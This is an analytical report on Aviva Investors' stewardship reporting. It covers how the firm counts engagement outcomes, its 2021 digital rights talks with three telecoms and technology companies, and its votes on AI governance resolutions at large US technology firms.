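# Aviva Investors' reports on its AI and digital rights engagement, and what changed at the companies

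## What do Aviva Investors' stewardship reports contain, and what do they count as an outcome?

Aviva Investors is the asset management arm of Aviva, a British insurer. It invests in shares, bonds, property and infrastructure for Aviva's insurance and pension customers and for outside clients. The firm managed about £246 billion at 30 June 2025, according to Fund EcoMarket's directory entry for one of its funds, *Aviva Investors Stewardship UK Equity Fund UK*.

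Aviva Investors publishes an annual review of how it uses the influence that comes with those holdings. This work, called stewardship, consists of monitoring companies, talking to them, voting and deciding what to own. Technology companies are among its targets. The 2021 review includes a detailed case study on digital rights, meaning human rights as they apply online, chiefly privacy, freedom of expression and access to information. The firm has published much less on AI. How far its reports show that companies changed on either subject, and that Aviva Investors contributed, depends largely on what the firm means when it records an "outcome".

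A share in a listed company normally carries a vote at the annual general meeting (AGM), where shareholders elect directors and vote on matters such as executive pay. An asset manager usually casts those votes for its clients. Between AGMs, it can write to the company or meet its executives, alone or with other investors. If the company refuses to change, the manager can escalate by voting against directors, filing its own resolution or selling the shares.

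In an interview that Aviva Investors published in July 2026, its head of stewardship, Richard Butters, described a yearly cycle: the firm talks to clients before the calendar year begins, then talks to companies, then votes, and after the voting season ends around July, it discusses the next year's themes with clients. This process doesn't give a manager control of a company, and one manager's stake in a large company is usually a small minority. Louise Piffaut (2023) conceded as much in *Fairness, climate action and nature protection*, when reviewing the firm's work on company boards: "We simply can't move markets on our own."

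### The UK Stewardship Code

Much of the annual reviews' structure comes from the UK Stewardship Code, a voluntary reporting standard run by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British regulator for audit and corporate reporting. According to the FRC's *UK Stewardship Code* page, the 2020 version had twelve principles for asset owners and asset managers, who had to "apply and explain" them, meaning follow the principles and describe how they had done so. To become a signatory, an investor sent the FRC a stewardship report. If the FRC judged the reporting good enough, it added the investor to a public list.

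Aviva Investors' 2021 review follows the twelve principles of the UK Stewardship Code almost heading by heading. Aon's *UK Stewardship Code* (2024), a report by another signatory, also takes them in order, from purpose, governance and conflicts of interest, through well-functioning markets and client needs, to engagement, collaboration, escalation and the exercise of voting rights. There was a practical reason to use this structure. JD Supra's *UK Stewardship Code 2020 raises the bar* reports that, in the first round of applications under the 2020 Code, the FRC found that unsuccessful applicants had commonly failed to address all the principles.

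A new version of the UK Stewardship Code applies from 1 January 2026 and splits reporting into two parts. According to the FRC's *UK Stewardship Code 2026* guide, signatories must submit a Policy and Context Disclosure every four years, covering their organisation, investment beliefs, governance, resources, policies, conflicts of interest and dialogue with clients. They must also submit an Activities and Outcomes Report every year on what they did and what it achieved. The investor's governing body must approve both, and the chair, chief executive or chief investment officer must sign them. Six principles replace the previous twelve. Collaboration and escalation no longer have their own principles, so it may be harder for readers to find what an investor did when a company refused its requests.

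The FRC assesses signatories' reporting. Under its *How to report on the UK Stewardship Code 2026*, it judges the annual report against short prompts attached to each principle and does not count documents that a signatory merely links to. The procedure does not involve asking companies why they changed a policy. Signatories also choose their own case studies. The FRC's *UK Stewardship Code 2026 Factsheet* encourages signatories to make these case studies specific and broadly representative of the asset classes they invest in, but allows them to protect confidentiality. Signatory status is therefore decent evidence that an investor explains its methods, but weak evidence about any particular result.

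Aviva Investors has been a signatory since the start of the 2020 Code. The FRC included it in the first list, and the FRC's *UK Stewardship Code Signatories* (2024) gives 2021 as its starting year. The FRC listed it among the successful applicants again in spring 2023. By January 2026, when the last approvals under the 2020 Code came through, it was one of 291 signatories that together managed £57.3 trillion, according to the FRC's *Latest signatories announced ahead of transition to UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2026).

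Aviva Investors is still on the FRC's list of signatories, *UK Stewardship Code signatory list at 9/7/2026* (2026). The FRC is treating 2026 as a transition year, in which existing signatories who submit a report stay on the list without an immediate assessment, and assessments resume in 2027. The July listing is therefore based on what the firm reported under the old Code.

The FRC's announcements name organisations, not documents, so it is partly a guess which review supported which application. The 2020 review was probably the basis for the first listing, and the 2022 review for the spring 2023 listing. Aviva Investors introduced the 2022 review with a declaration of support for the Code, which is consistent with that use. It is less clear whether the *Sustainability review 2025*, published in June 2026, was meant to support an application. The FRC accepts stewardship reporting within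 a wider sustainability report, so the review could be used for one, but Aviva Investors does not mention the Code in its web summary.

### What Aviva Investors counts

The notes to that web summary give the most careful definitions. Aviva Investors defines a company engagement as an interaction with a company on sustainability or governance, led by its public markets environmental, social and governance (ESG) team. Fund managers and analysts may join the team's meetings, but Aviva Investors does not count meetings they lead themselves. A "substantive" engagement is targeted and tailored, and can be a one-to-one meeting, correspondence, a group meeting or a response to a consultation. An outcome is a change in an entity's behaviour "in line with one of our prior engagement asks".

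In 2023 the firm still called outcomes "engagement wins", with nearly the same definition, and it marked some of them as "material". Piffaut's article defines a material win as "Meaningful changes in terms of materiality of governance, social and environmental impact". This definition is close to circular and sets no threshold, so an outsider could not use it to sort wins into material and immaterial ones. By the firm's own classification, about two thirds of its wins in the first half of 2023 were not material.

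The published totals look like a series at first glance.

| Period | Company engagements | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 1,500 targeted, plus 1,900 other interactions | 90 |
| 2022 | 3,328 | no total on the highlights page |
| January to June 2023 | 2,763, of which 870 substantive | 103, of which 36 material |
| 2024, one climate programme only | over 135, with 86 companies | 50 |

Aviva Investors' engagement counts from different years are not directly comparable. Its press release on the 2020 review listed over 1,500 targeted engagements separately from 1,900 interactions through joint initiatives and written communications. The 2022 figure of 3,328 is close to the sum of the two, so comparing it with 1,500 alone would suggest a doubling that probably never happened. The press release also refers to "over 1,500 engagements with companies" in one place and engagement with "over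 1,500 companies" in another, which are different quantities because the firm can contact one company several times in a year. The 2020 total included work by the ESG, equity and credit teams, whereas the 2025 definition excludes anything led by an investment team.

The outcomes are even less reliable. For 2020, the firm said it had "helped drive" positive changes in corporate behaviour in all 90 of them, a stronger causal claim than its later definition supports. Yet one of its examples was a call for social media platforms to strengthen their controls on objectionable content. Under the later definition, only a platform's response to that call could be an outcome. Another example, holding the Brazilian government to account over deforestation in the Amazon, also describes something investors did, and it concerns a government rather than a company.

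In the first six months of 2023, the firm counted 103 wins, more than in the whole of 2020. Companies may have become more responsive, the firm may have made more requests, or its analysts may have begun to log smaller changes. It is impossible to tell from the totals alone which of these happened. The 50 outcomes for 2024 in Aviva Investors' *Climate stewardship 2030 programme* (2025) come from a single programme aimed at high-emitting companies and do not cover the firm's work on technology.

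These totals can't be used to calculate a success rate because none of them includes the number of requests still open. The 103 wins equal about 12% of the 870 substantive engagements, but a change in 2023 may answer a request from 2021, several meetings may concern one request, and one meeting may cover several requests.

### Matching a request and causing a change

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, sells software that ranks job applicants. In March, Aviva Investors writes to ask for a human rights impact assessment, a structured study of how the product might harm people's rights. In October, Larkfield publishes one. Aviva Investors can record this as an outcome because the company's behaviour changed in a way that matches an earlier request.

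If Larkfield's board had commissioned the assessment in January because its biggest customer refused to renew a contract without it, the assessment would have appeared in October even without the letter. It would still count as an outcome, because the definition requires only that the change follow the request and resemble it. The analyst who logs the outcome may never learn about the customer, so this can happen without anyone lying.

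The definition can also miss some of an investor's influence. If Larkfield had read the letter, declined to publish anything and quietly withdrawn the riskiest feature of its software, the investor might have achieved more than it asked for. But the withdrawal wouldn't count as an outcome, because the investor never asked for it.

Piffaut's article contains an example of the first problem. The average share of women on Japanese boards rose from 8.7% in 2021 to over 12% in 2023. She attributed this largely to investor sentiment and cited it as proof that persistent joint engagement works. Aviva Investors had pressed for the change, and in September 2022 it co-signed a letter to the Tokyo Stock Exchange through the Asian Corporate Governance Association. But many other investors were also pressing for it, corporate reform was already under way in Japan, and the government later finalised a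 requirement of 30% by 2030 for companies in the exchange's top tier. The rise matched the firm's request, but nobody knows how much of it would have occurred without that request.

Milestones would narrow the gap somewhat. A milestone is a defined step, ideally with a date, that lets an outsider judge progress on a request. For Larkfield, the investor might have asked in March for a named director to take responsibility by June, a published scope for the study by August and the full assessment by December. If the company had done nothing for a year and then met each step soon after a meeting about it, that would be stronger evidence of influence than a single publication in October. Milestones also make unsuccessful requests visible through missed dates, whereas a count of outcomes leaves those requests out.

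Even if a company met every milestone, the customer could still have been the reason it changed. To judge the investor's influence, a reader would want to know when the company made its decision, what other pressures it faced at the time and what similar companies did without receiving a letter. The FRC asked for part of this information in a guide to engagement reporting under the 2020 Code, calling for case studies that set out the investor's objectives, methods, role and contribution. A count of outcomes includes none of these details, so readers would have to look for them in case studies.

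Aviva Investors' clients have the same difficulty. Darren Roberts, who leads on sustainable investing at Aviva's Investment, Wealth and Retirement business, also took part in the July 2026 interview. His business hires Aviva Investors and other managers, who engage with thousands of companies a year. He asked how anyone gets "meaningful evidence of stewardship activity across such a large piece of work", and his answer was mostly dialogue with the managers. He also said it would be invaluable to understand how managers set engagement objectives and how those objectives progress in practice. Outside readers probably can't work this out from the annual totals, since even a sister company in the same group still wants to know it.

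### The extent of the published record

Aviva Investors' *Policies* page has nine annual reviews, covering 2015 to 2023. The first is 28 pages long and the last is 137. Their length doubled from 40 to 80 pages with the 2018 edition and grew from 78 to 116 with the 2020 edition, in time for the first applications under the 2020 Code. Aviva Investors has since added the *Sustainability review 2025* and a quarterly stewardship update for the second quarter of 2026.

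The figures in the table come from much shorter documents: a press release, web pages of highlights and an article on the AGM season. The firm writes these around its priorities for the year, which in 2023 were the cost of living, the low-carbon transition and the loss of nature, not AI or digital rights. A subject missing from a highlights page may still take up several pages of the full review, and a company meeting may leave no public record. The absence of AI from a summary is therefore not evidence that Aviva Investors did nothing about AI that year. The 2021 digital rights case study matters because it names companies and lists the firm's requests to them, which outsiders can compare with what the companies later did.

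## Which companies did Aviva Investors press on digital rights, and what did it claim?

The digital rights case study in Aviva Investors' 2021 review names three companies: the telecoms groups América Móvil of Mexico and Telefónica of Spain, and South Korea's Samsung Electronics. Aviva Investors led talks with all three on behalf of a wider group of investors. It also supported other investors in talks with 12 more companies and signed a joint statement sent to 26 technology and telecoms companies.

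This work was part of a broader human rights programme. Mirza Baig of Aviva Investors told ESG Guide in an interview that the firm's agenda varies by industry. It looks at conflict minerals and land acquisition in mining and oil, supply-chain labour standards in retail, and data security and free expression in technology and media.

### The joint statement

In 2021, 77 investors and investor representatives with a combined US$5.9 trillion under management signed Ranking Digital Rights' *Investor Statement on Corporate Accountability for Digital Rights*. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) is a non-profit initiative that scores technology and telecoms companies on their published policies. According to the 2021 review, Aviva Investors joined 77 other investors, but the 77 names include its own. The other signatories ranged from large asset managers such as Amundi and Nordea to orders of Catholic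 nuns and the campaign group SumOfUs. If Aviva Investors' assets were close to the £246 billion it managed in 2025, they made up roughly a twentieth of the total.

The investors urged companies to do four things:

1. **Govern human rights risks.** Publish a human rights policy, hold the board and management accountable for it, and study how the whole business may affect privacy and freedom of expression.
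2. **Show how policies work in practice.** Publish enough data for users and outsiders to understand how a service restricts or shapes speech, and how the company deals with risks to users.
3. **Give users control over their data.** Let people decide whether the company collects their data at all, and for what purpose, and give them a remedy when something goes wrong.
4. **Account for harms from algorithms and targeted advertising.** Disclose how the company develops and uses these systems, say where it uses them and under what rules, and release relevant data.

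The demand on algorithms is the statement's main link to AI. It covers software that decides which posts, videos or advertisements a person sees. The investors' listed concerns included racial and gender discrimination "due to artificial intelligence and algorithmic bias". RDR had begun assessing algorithms and targeted advertising in 2020. It found that companies disclosed little about how they used and trained their algorithms, or how these and advertising systems together shaped what people saw.

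On algorithms, the investors mostly wanted disclosure. A company could meet much of this demand by publishing the rules for a harmful recommendation system without changing the system. The phrase "account for harms" might require more, but the statement includes no test for it.

### How the joint programme worked

The Investor Alliance for Human Rights coordinated the talks and used RDR's data as evidence. By March 2024 its programme covered 21 of the 26 companies RDR assessed, including América Móvil, Samsung and Telefónica. The other five were Etisalat, Ooredoo, Verizon/Yahoo, VK and X.

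In a joint programme like this, the lead investor usually arranges the meetings, presents the requests and follows up on the answers. Supporting investors may join the calls and suggest questions, and their holdings strengthen the requests. Aviva Investors therefore didn't do equal work at all 15 companies it was involved with. Its contribution should be easiest to judge at the three companies where it led, though it spoke for other investors there too.

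RDR groups its assessments into three areas: governance, freedom of expression and privacy. Its staff presented the results for telecoms companies to investors at a webinar in January 2023, according to the slides for Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Sizing Up Big Telecom on Human Rights* (2023). RDR assesses what a company discloses about its policies and practices up to a cut-off date, which was 31 August 2025 for Ranking Digital Rights' *Telecommunications companies* (2026). A company's score is the average across the services RDR evaluates, with each weighted equally. If a company scored 60 for its mobile service and 40 for its broadband, it would get 50 overall, even if the mobile service had ten times as many customers.

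This method suits investors because it produces requests they can check by seeing whether a company had published a policy by the cut-off date. But a better score is only limited evidence that a company treats users better, since it could gain points for publishing a careful policy on government requests for data and then apply that policy badly.

### The requests to América Móvil, Samsung and Telefónica

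Aviva Investors asked the three companies to carry out human rights due diligence. The term comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a standard that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. It means identifying the harm a business may cause to people, acting to prevent or reduce it, checking whether the action worked, and reporting publicly what was done. For example, before entering a country, a telecoms operator might study how it would respond if the government ordered it to shut down the network. Vaidehee Sachdev, who led Aviva Investors' research and engagement on social issues, said in an article by Aviva Investors (2022) that investors have reason to care because a company's approach to human rights is a sign of how it deals with people more generally.

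The firm also wanted reporting aligned with the UN Guiding Principles, under which companies should prioritize the most severe risks to people. These may differ from the largest risks to profits. A data leak that exposes a few hundred political dissidents, for example, might cost an operator almost nothing and still be among the worst harms it could cause. In its reports, a company would explain which risks it considers most serious and how it handles them, so that investors could judge whether its due diligence is substantive.

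Another request concerned government demands and censorship. Governments order telecoms and internet companies to hand over user records, intercept calls, block websites and remove posts. Companies that disclose these demands usually publish a transparency report with the number from each country, their type and how often the company complied. Some governments forbid this disclosure, so a company may be unable to meet the request everywhere. The reported number can rise because governments made more demands or because the company counted them better.

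Finally, Aviva Investors asked for clearer handling of user data. In practice, a company would have to explain what data it collects, why, how long it keeps it and who else receives it. This request is more modest than the joint statement's demand for user control, because a company can clearly explain data collection that users cannot refuse.

These requests didn't cover algorithms or targeted advertising. América Móvil, Samsung and Telefónica all received the joint statement, so they knew what the investors wanted, but the case study doesn't show Aviva Investors pursuing either topic in its own talks. Its analysts were aware of the issue. In September 2021, Piffaut and Devereux (2021), in *Investors should confront the dark side of tech*, named the privacy problems raised by AI and facial recognition, along with hate content and children's safety online. They urged investors to engage with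 technology firms "where possible", but didn't set out a request to any particular company.

### What "receptive" means

Aviva Investors reported that the companies were "receptive", but receptiveness doesn't meet the firm's own definition of an outcome. It reported no completed change or dated milestone at any of them.

The word also covers companies that started from very different positions. Telefónica announced that it had come first among the 12 telecoms companies in RDR's 2022 ranking, for the third time in a row. It therefore already led the ranking before the 2021 talks and was probably doing more of what the investors wanted than any other operator, so a warm response from it was to be expected. A commitment from América Móvil or Samsung might have been more informative, but the case study doesn't say which company agreed to what.

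Aviva Investors' modest wording has some merit. Large companies can easily take more than a year to commission and publish a human rights assessment, and Aviva Investors didn't claim a good conversation as an outcome. Investors couldn't count on getting a conversation, either. Kuykendal, Gregory and Dorett (2022), in *Increasing demand by investors for corporate accountability from tech companies*, complained that some companies had declined to meet shareholders and that big technology companies were largely failing to act. Dorett directed the Investor Alliance, and the other two worked for investors that had signed the 2021 statement.

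Aviva Investors had taken a harder line with companies that scored low on a different ranking, the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark. Its *Protecting human rights through the power of benchmarks* describes votes against 40 of these companies in 2019, including Starbucks and Prada. The firm voted against the director most responsible for human rights, the discharge of the board (a vote to release directors from liability for the year) or the annual report and accounts. The benchmark added technology companies, including Amazon and Samsung, in its 2019 edition, and Aviva Investors planned to keep voting against low scorers in 2020. The firm's account of its digital rights talks in 2021 does not link low RDR scores to any such votes.

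### The social media claim for 2020

Aviva Investors claimed a result in the press release on its 2020 review, but not in the case study a year later. In the press release, it counted the call for social media platforms to "strengthen controls against objectionable content" as an outcome. It did not name the initiative, but this was almost certainly the joint campaign led by NZ Super Fund, New Zealand's state pension reserve fund. The campaign's open letter, reproduced on NZ Super Fund's *Media statements* page, used nearly the same words to press Facebook, Alphabet and Twitter for stronger controls on the livestreaming and spread of such content.

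The campaign began after a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch on 15 March 2019 and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. NZ Super Fund's *Collaborative Engagement with the Social Media Companies* (2021) reports that the video stayed online for nearly an hour before New Zealand police alerted Facebook, whose algorithms had failed to recognise it. The fund eventually recruited 105 other investors, who wrote to the chairs of Facebook, Alphabet and Twitter and met company executives, but none of the three companies would let them meet a board member.

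As the first anniversary approached, the investors published their open letter. They wanted clear lines of responsibility for preventing the spread of such material, and enough resources to combat it. They considered filing a shareholder resolution but decided against it because founders and other insiders held shares with extra votes. NZ Super Fund thanked Aviva Investors for helping to lead the meetings with Twitter and counted it among 13 "trusted advisors".

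One change at a company matches the campaign's requests. In late 2020, Facebook told the investors that it had strengthened the charter of its board's audit and risk committee. The charter now explicitly covered the sharing of content that breaks Facebook's rules, and committed the company to prevent such abuse as well as to monitor and reduce it. NZ Super Fund called the change "directly attributable" to the engagement. The fund was well placed to know what the investors had asked for, but it did not explain how Facebook's board reached the decision. Governments were also pressing the platforms at the time, through the voluntary Christchurch Call and, in Australia, a law with fines of up to 10% of a company's annual turnover.

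In its April 2021 press release, Aviva Investors named the call for change as an outcome, though it could have named the charter change. The press office may have shortened a fuller entry in the review. Even so, the charter change was at Facebook, whereas Aviva Investors' distinctive contribution was to the meetings with Twitter, and NZ Super Fund reported no equivalent governance change at Twitter.

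All three platforms also strengthened their technical controls after Christchurch, according to NZ Super Fund, which did not credit the investors with this. The campaign commissioned a review from the Brainbox Institute, a New Zealand consultancy and think tank, which found that the new measures were very likely to reduce the spread of similar material but highly unlikely to stop it altogether. This is because there is always a delay between new content being uploaded and being classified as objectionable.

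NZ Super Fund added that less material had circulated after later attacks in Halle, Germany, in October 2019 and Glendale, Arizona, in May 2020. The Halle attack came before the open letter, so the letter can't have caused the improvement there, though the investors' earlier letters and meetings might have contributed. The evidence supports a limited version of Aviva Investors' claim, which is that it took an active part in a campaign that Facebook responded to by changing a board committee's charter.

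### Digital rights work after 2021

Aviva Investors' summaries contain little about the outcome of the 2021 talks. The web page for its *Sustainability review* (2026) has headings for substantive engagements, positive outcomes and votes during 2025, but doesn't mention a digital rights case. The talks may have continued, since the Investor Alliance still had América Móvil, Samsung and Telefónica in its programme in March 2024. However, the Alliance's list doesn't show which investors lead on each company, so it is unclear whether Aviva Investors kept its role.

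Other investors have been more specific about their part in the programme. One described in its *Responsible Investments Report 2025* co-leading the talks with Amazon and asking for a human rights impact assessment of Amazon.com. It gave the status as "ongoing" and acknowledged that the company was progressing slowly.

Investors in Meta, Facebook's parent company, turned the joint statement's concern about targeted advertising into a shareholder resolution. Kuykendal and colleagues explained that a group led by Mercy Investment Services and supported by NEI Investments asked for an independent assessment of how Meta's advertising policies and practices affect human rights. The resolution won a majority among shareholders outside the company in 2022, and the group filed it again for 2023. Mercy and NEI had signed the same statement as Aviva Investors, but their resolution asked one company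 for one document and specified the systems it should examine.

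## What has Aviva Investors done about AI, and how far has it escalated?

Aviva Investors has voted for most of the AI resolutions that other shareholders put to the largest technology companies, and it has joined other investors in pressing companies and lawmakers on AI. It has not reported filing an AI resolution of its own, or voting against a director or selling a holding because of AI.

In its latest statement on the subject, an August 2026 review of the AGM season, Aviva Investors (2026) reported more shareholder resolutions to abolish supermajority voting rules and to "improve governance of AI, which we widely supported". (A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, often two thirds, to approve certain changes.) The firm didn't say how many AI resolutions it had backed or at which companies. Its earlier votes are easier to check because the research firm Morningstar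 collected them.

### Votes on AI resolutions

In *Investor Views on AI Oversight*, Stewart and Meng (2025) compared how 35 asset managers voted on 15 AI resolutions at US companies between December 2023 and February 2025. Aviva Investors supported 12 of the resolutions, or 80%, which was fairly typical of the 15 European managers, whose support averaged 77%. Support among the 20 American managers averaged 30%. Allianz Global Investors, Amundi, Candriam and Nordea supported every resolution they voted on.

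Twelve of the resolutions were at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The figures in brackets in the table exclude founders, executives, directors and strategic investors, where this changes the result.

| Meeting | Request | Aviva Investors' vote | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | For | 21% |
| Apple, February 2024 | Report on AI use and ethical guidelines | For | 38% |
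| Amazon, May 2024 | New board committee on AI and human rights | For | 10% (11%) |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on generative AI misinformation | For | 17% (54%) |
| Meta, May 2024 | Human rights impact assessment of AI-driven targeted advertising | For | 14% (46%) |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Make the audit committee responsible for overseeing AI | For | 7% (19%) |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on generative AI misinformation | For | 18% (46%) |
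| Alphabet, June 2024 | Human rights impact assessment of AI-driven targeted advertising | For | 19% (48%) |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on the risks of supplying AI for new oil and gas production | Against | 10% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | For | 19% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on the sourcing of data for AI | Against | 36% |
| Apple, February 2025 | Report on the sourcing of data for AI | For | 12% |

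None of these resolutions won a majority of all votes. Aviva Investors also backed requests for reports on AI use, which received 43% of the vote at Netflix and 24% at Warner Bros. Discovery. It opposed a resolution asking the restaurant chain Chipotle to report on how AI and automation affect its workers.

The votes on targeted advertising at Meta and Alphabet come closest to the joint digital rights statement of 2021. The firm's own requests to companies that year did not include targeted advertising.

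The firm's reasons mostly concern financial risks that shareholders cannot assess without more information. In 2023 it explained its support for the Microsoft misinformation resolution in a single sentence about the risks of AI. In 2024 it was more specific, citing gaps in Microsoft's reporting on whether its measures against misinformation worked. Aberdeen and Legal & General, two large British competitors, opposed the 2024 resolution because they thought Microsoft already reported well on the subject.

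At Alphabet, Aviva Investors supported the change to the audit committee's charter partly because it would not create a new oversight structure. But two weeks earlier it had voted to create one at Amazon, where only about a tenth of shareholders agreed. Stewart and Meng quote no reason from the firm for the Amazon vote. The reason they print for its vote on Alphabet's advertising is almost certainly a mistake, since it concerns the audit committee. They also list Legal & General and Schroders as opponents there, though both voted in favour.

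The two votes on data sourcing are hard to reconcile. In December 2024, Aviva Investors opposed the Microsoft resolution because it considered the company's existing practices sufficient. Eleven weeks later it supported an almost identical one at Apple, citing a lawsuit over eavesdropping by Apple's assistant Siri and Apple's partnership with OpenAI, which faced several copyright cases. But Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was much deeper. Aberdeen voted for the Microsoft resolution because the company had pledged to prevent copyright infringement but hadn't published a detailed strategy. Aviva Investors may have thought Microsoft's overall reporting on AI was better than Apple's, which would be a fair reason to treat them differently, but it didn't explain which of Microsoft's practices it considered sufficient.

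In a March 2025 preview, Aviva Investors (2025) predicted more resolutions in fields "where risks are less understood", including AI, and said it would judge proposals by their contribution to long-term value. Alphabet's 2025 ballot included resolutions on AI training data and AI-driven advertising, and the British investment manager Ruffer supported both, according to its *Voting spotlight*. Aviva Investors' review of the voting season that summer discussed its votes on executive pay, the living wage and natural gas but did not mention AI.

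### Support for shareholder resolutions in 2025 and 2026

In the first half of 2026, Aviva Investors supported a larger share of governance resolutions than a year earlier and a smaller share of social and environmental ones. The table uses the percentages and totals in Aviva Investors' August 2026 report. The numbers in brackets are votes in favour, calculated from those figures.

| Type | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
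|---|---|---|
| Governance | 33.1% of 622 (206) | 45.6% of 417 (190) |
| Social | 36.3% of 168 (61) | 24.6% of 138 (34) |
| Environmental | 54.8% of 104 (57) | 38.9% of 90 (35) |
| All, including miscellaneous | 36.1% of 904 (326) | 39.9% of 649 (259) |

The firm therefore backed fewer governance resolutions than in 2025, even though the percentage it backed rose. The figures also group AI resolutions with those on supermajority rules, so the rise could have come mostly from the supermajority resolutions.

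Aviva Investors linked the overall increase to a November 2025 decision by the US Securities and Exchange Commission to give companies more freedom to leave shareholder resolutions off the ballot. The firm argued that the resolutions that remained were typically material and strategic because companies had chosen to include them. This explanation fits the governance figures, but companies could also leave out social and environmental resolutions, and the firm's support for those fell.

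Aviva Investors discusses resolutions on the governance of AI under governance, whereas NILGOSC, a Northern Irish local government pension fund, put Apple's 2025 resolution on AI data under "Human Rights & Workforce" in its voting record. Stewart (2026), in *Sustainability*, counted 13 well-supported resolutions on core social topics in the year to June 2025. Eight of them were at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and Morningstar describes those eight as resolutions on technology oversight.

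A request for a human rights impact assessment of targeted advertising could go in either category, as could requests about privacy and child safety. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (Glass Lewis, 2026) lists proposals on both privacy and child safety on a single company's 2026 ballot. If Aviva Investors counts these as social, it could have supported nearly every resolution on board oversight of AI while opposing more of those on digital rights. The fall in social support might also be unrelated to technology, since the same ballot included proposals on US work visas and human rights in Gaza.

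Aviva Investors has also published two different figures for its support of social resolutions in the first half of 2025. *The power of governance* (2025) reports that the firm supported 46% of 138 resolutions. In 2026, the firm gave 36.3% of 168 for the same six months. These figures imply about 63 and 61 votes in favour, so the main change was in which resolutions the firm counted. The environmental total also grew, from 99 to 104, with almost no change in the number supported.

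One possible reason is the treatment of "anti-ESG" resolutions, which generally ask companies to abandon or justify environmental and social policies. Aviva Investors' *Striking a balance* (2024) excluded these from its support figure. If the firm did the same in 2025 but included them in 2026, it would have added resolutions that it had almost always opposed. Aviva Investors did not explain the difference, so it is too early to call it a correction. But comparing the original 46% with the 24.6% for 2026 will probably exaggerate the fall in support.

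### Joint work on AI

Aviva Investors belongs to the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, which the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies, convened in 2022. Its parent company, Aviva, helped found the Alliance. The Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) lists Aviva Investors among the coalition's 64 investors, which together manage US$11.3 trillion. Aviva Investors probably joined before the coalition expanded in 2024, because Hill's *Urging Responsible AI Practices to Safeguard Trust and Mitigate Risks* lists it as a member when the coalition had only 32 financial institutions.

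The coalition works mainly through small groups of investors that contact selected technology companies. It first asked companies to publicly commit to principles for developing and using AI, as set out in World Benchmarking Alliance's *Investor Statement on Ethical AI*. Since February 2024 it has also asked about board oversight, how companies put their principles into practice, and human rights impact assessments for high-risk uses. Its guide for these conversations includes specific questions, such as whether a company's AI committee can veto or change a product, and whether the company publishes the scope and recommendations of its impact assessments.

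These are the most detailed AI requests that can be linked to Aviva Investors, but its role in them is unclear. Fidelity International, Boston Common Asset Management, Candriam and Amundi lead the investor group, and the World Benchmarking Alliance does not list which members speak to which companies. Aviva Investors might lead talks with several companies or only follow the coalition's quarterly updates.

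Some of this work began as a separate campaign on facial recognition. Martinez reported in *Investors raise human rights concerns over facial recognition technology* that Aviva Investors was among 20 investors raising concerns about racial and gender bias, accuracy, privacy and misuse. Candriam led the group and later merged the campaign into the coalition, as the World Benchmarking Alliance announced in February 2024.

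The firm has also tried to influence AI law. It appears in the Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *List of Signatories to the Investor Statement* (2023), which accompanied recommendations for strengthening the EU's proposed AI Act. The Alliance says 149 investors supported the statement, citing the need for continuing human rights due diligence. This fits what Aviva Investors calls "holistic stewardship", which means engaging both policymakers and companies so that each effort reinforces the other. A law can bind companies that ignore their shareholders, but one signature among 149 is weak evidence that Aviva Investors influenced the Act.

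### Escalation on AI, climate and human rights

Aviva Investors' escalation steps start with private dialogue, followed by joint pressure, votes against management, filing a resolution and, as a last resort, selling the investment. The firm has gone further on other subjects than on AI. At the retailer Costco's 2024 AGM, for example, it voted against the board chair over human rights. Costco had scored zero for five years on the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark's measures of due diligence. Aviva Investors reported that Costco was receptive to talks at first, but then said it could not give details of how it was dealing with child and forced labour in its supply chains.

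Under a standing rule, the firm has voted since 2022 against management at companies that are heavily exposed to deforestation and lack strong policies and targets. It uses the Forest 500 ranking to help identify the worst performers. In the first half of 2025 it voted against directors at 67 AGMs over nature and deforestation, and at 42 over climate. These figures have no separate category for AI. Any votes against directors over AI might fall under "people", which covers human rights and diversity, but the firm hasn't described one.

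Its climate escalation programme, launched in 2021, went further still. Aviva Investors chose 30 companies with very high emissions, gave them one to three years to meet its expectations, and committed to selling the shares and bonds of those that failed. In its AGM reports from 2024 to 2026, Aviva Investors set out no such list, deadline or threat of sale for AI.

Aviva Investors could build something similar using the World Benchmarking Alliance's findings, which already inform its votes on human rights. The Alliance assesses 200 technology companies on subjects that include AI principles and oversight. Aviva Investors could vote against the chair of any company that fell below a published standard, much as it does with deforestation.

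The strongest step Aviva Investors has reported on AI so far is voting for other shareholders' resolutions, which it sometimes treats as escalation. In 2025, shareholders filed similar resolutions on pay transparency at three British retailers. Aviva Investors voted against the one at Marks & Spencer because it preferred to continue talking, supported the one at JD Sports, and abstained at Next, which it had found "receptive". A company can therefore get a milder vote by responding well in meetings, before it changes anything.

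It is less clear that the AI votes followed failed talks. In the reasons for voting that Stewart and Meng reproduce, Aviva Investors does not mention meeting any of the companies, whereas Aberdeen describes discussions with Apple, Meta and Warner Bros. Discovery. Aviva Investors may have held similar meetings without mentioning them, or it may have judged the resolutions on their wording and the companies' published reports.

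There is also no sign of a sale. In early 2026 the parent company, Aviva, increased its holdings in Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, according to Equibles, a website that compiles US regulatory filings. Aviva held about $3.4 billion of Apple shares and $2.6 billion of Microsoft shares. These figures cover the whole group, and some purchases may have followed a stock market index, so the increases are not evidence that Aviva Investors was satisfied with how these companies govern AI.

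Two competitors have used more public methods. AXA IM, then the asset management arm of the French insurer AXA, co-filed resolutions at Meta and Alphabet in 2023. Filing takes more commitment than voting because under US rules an investor must have held the shares for at least a year, and it must put its name to a specific request before knowing how much support it will get. Schroders, a British asset manager that also belongs to the ethical AI coalition, has announced some votes against management before the meeting, which gives the company a chance to respond and lets other shareholders take the announcement into account.

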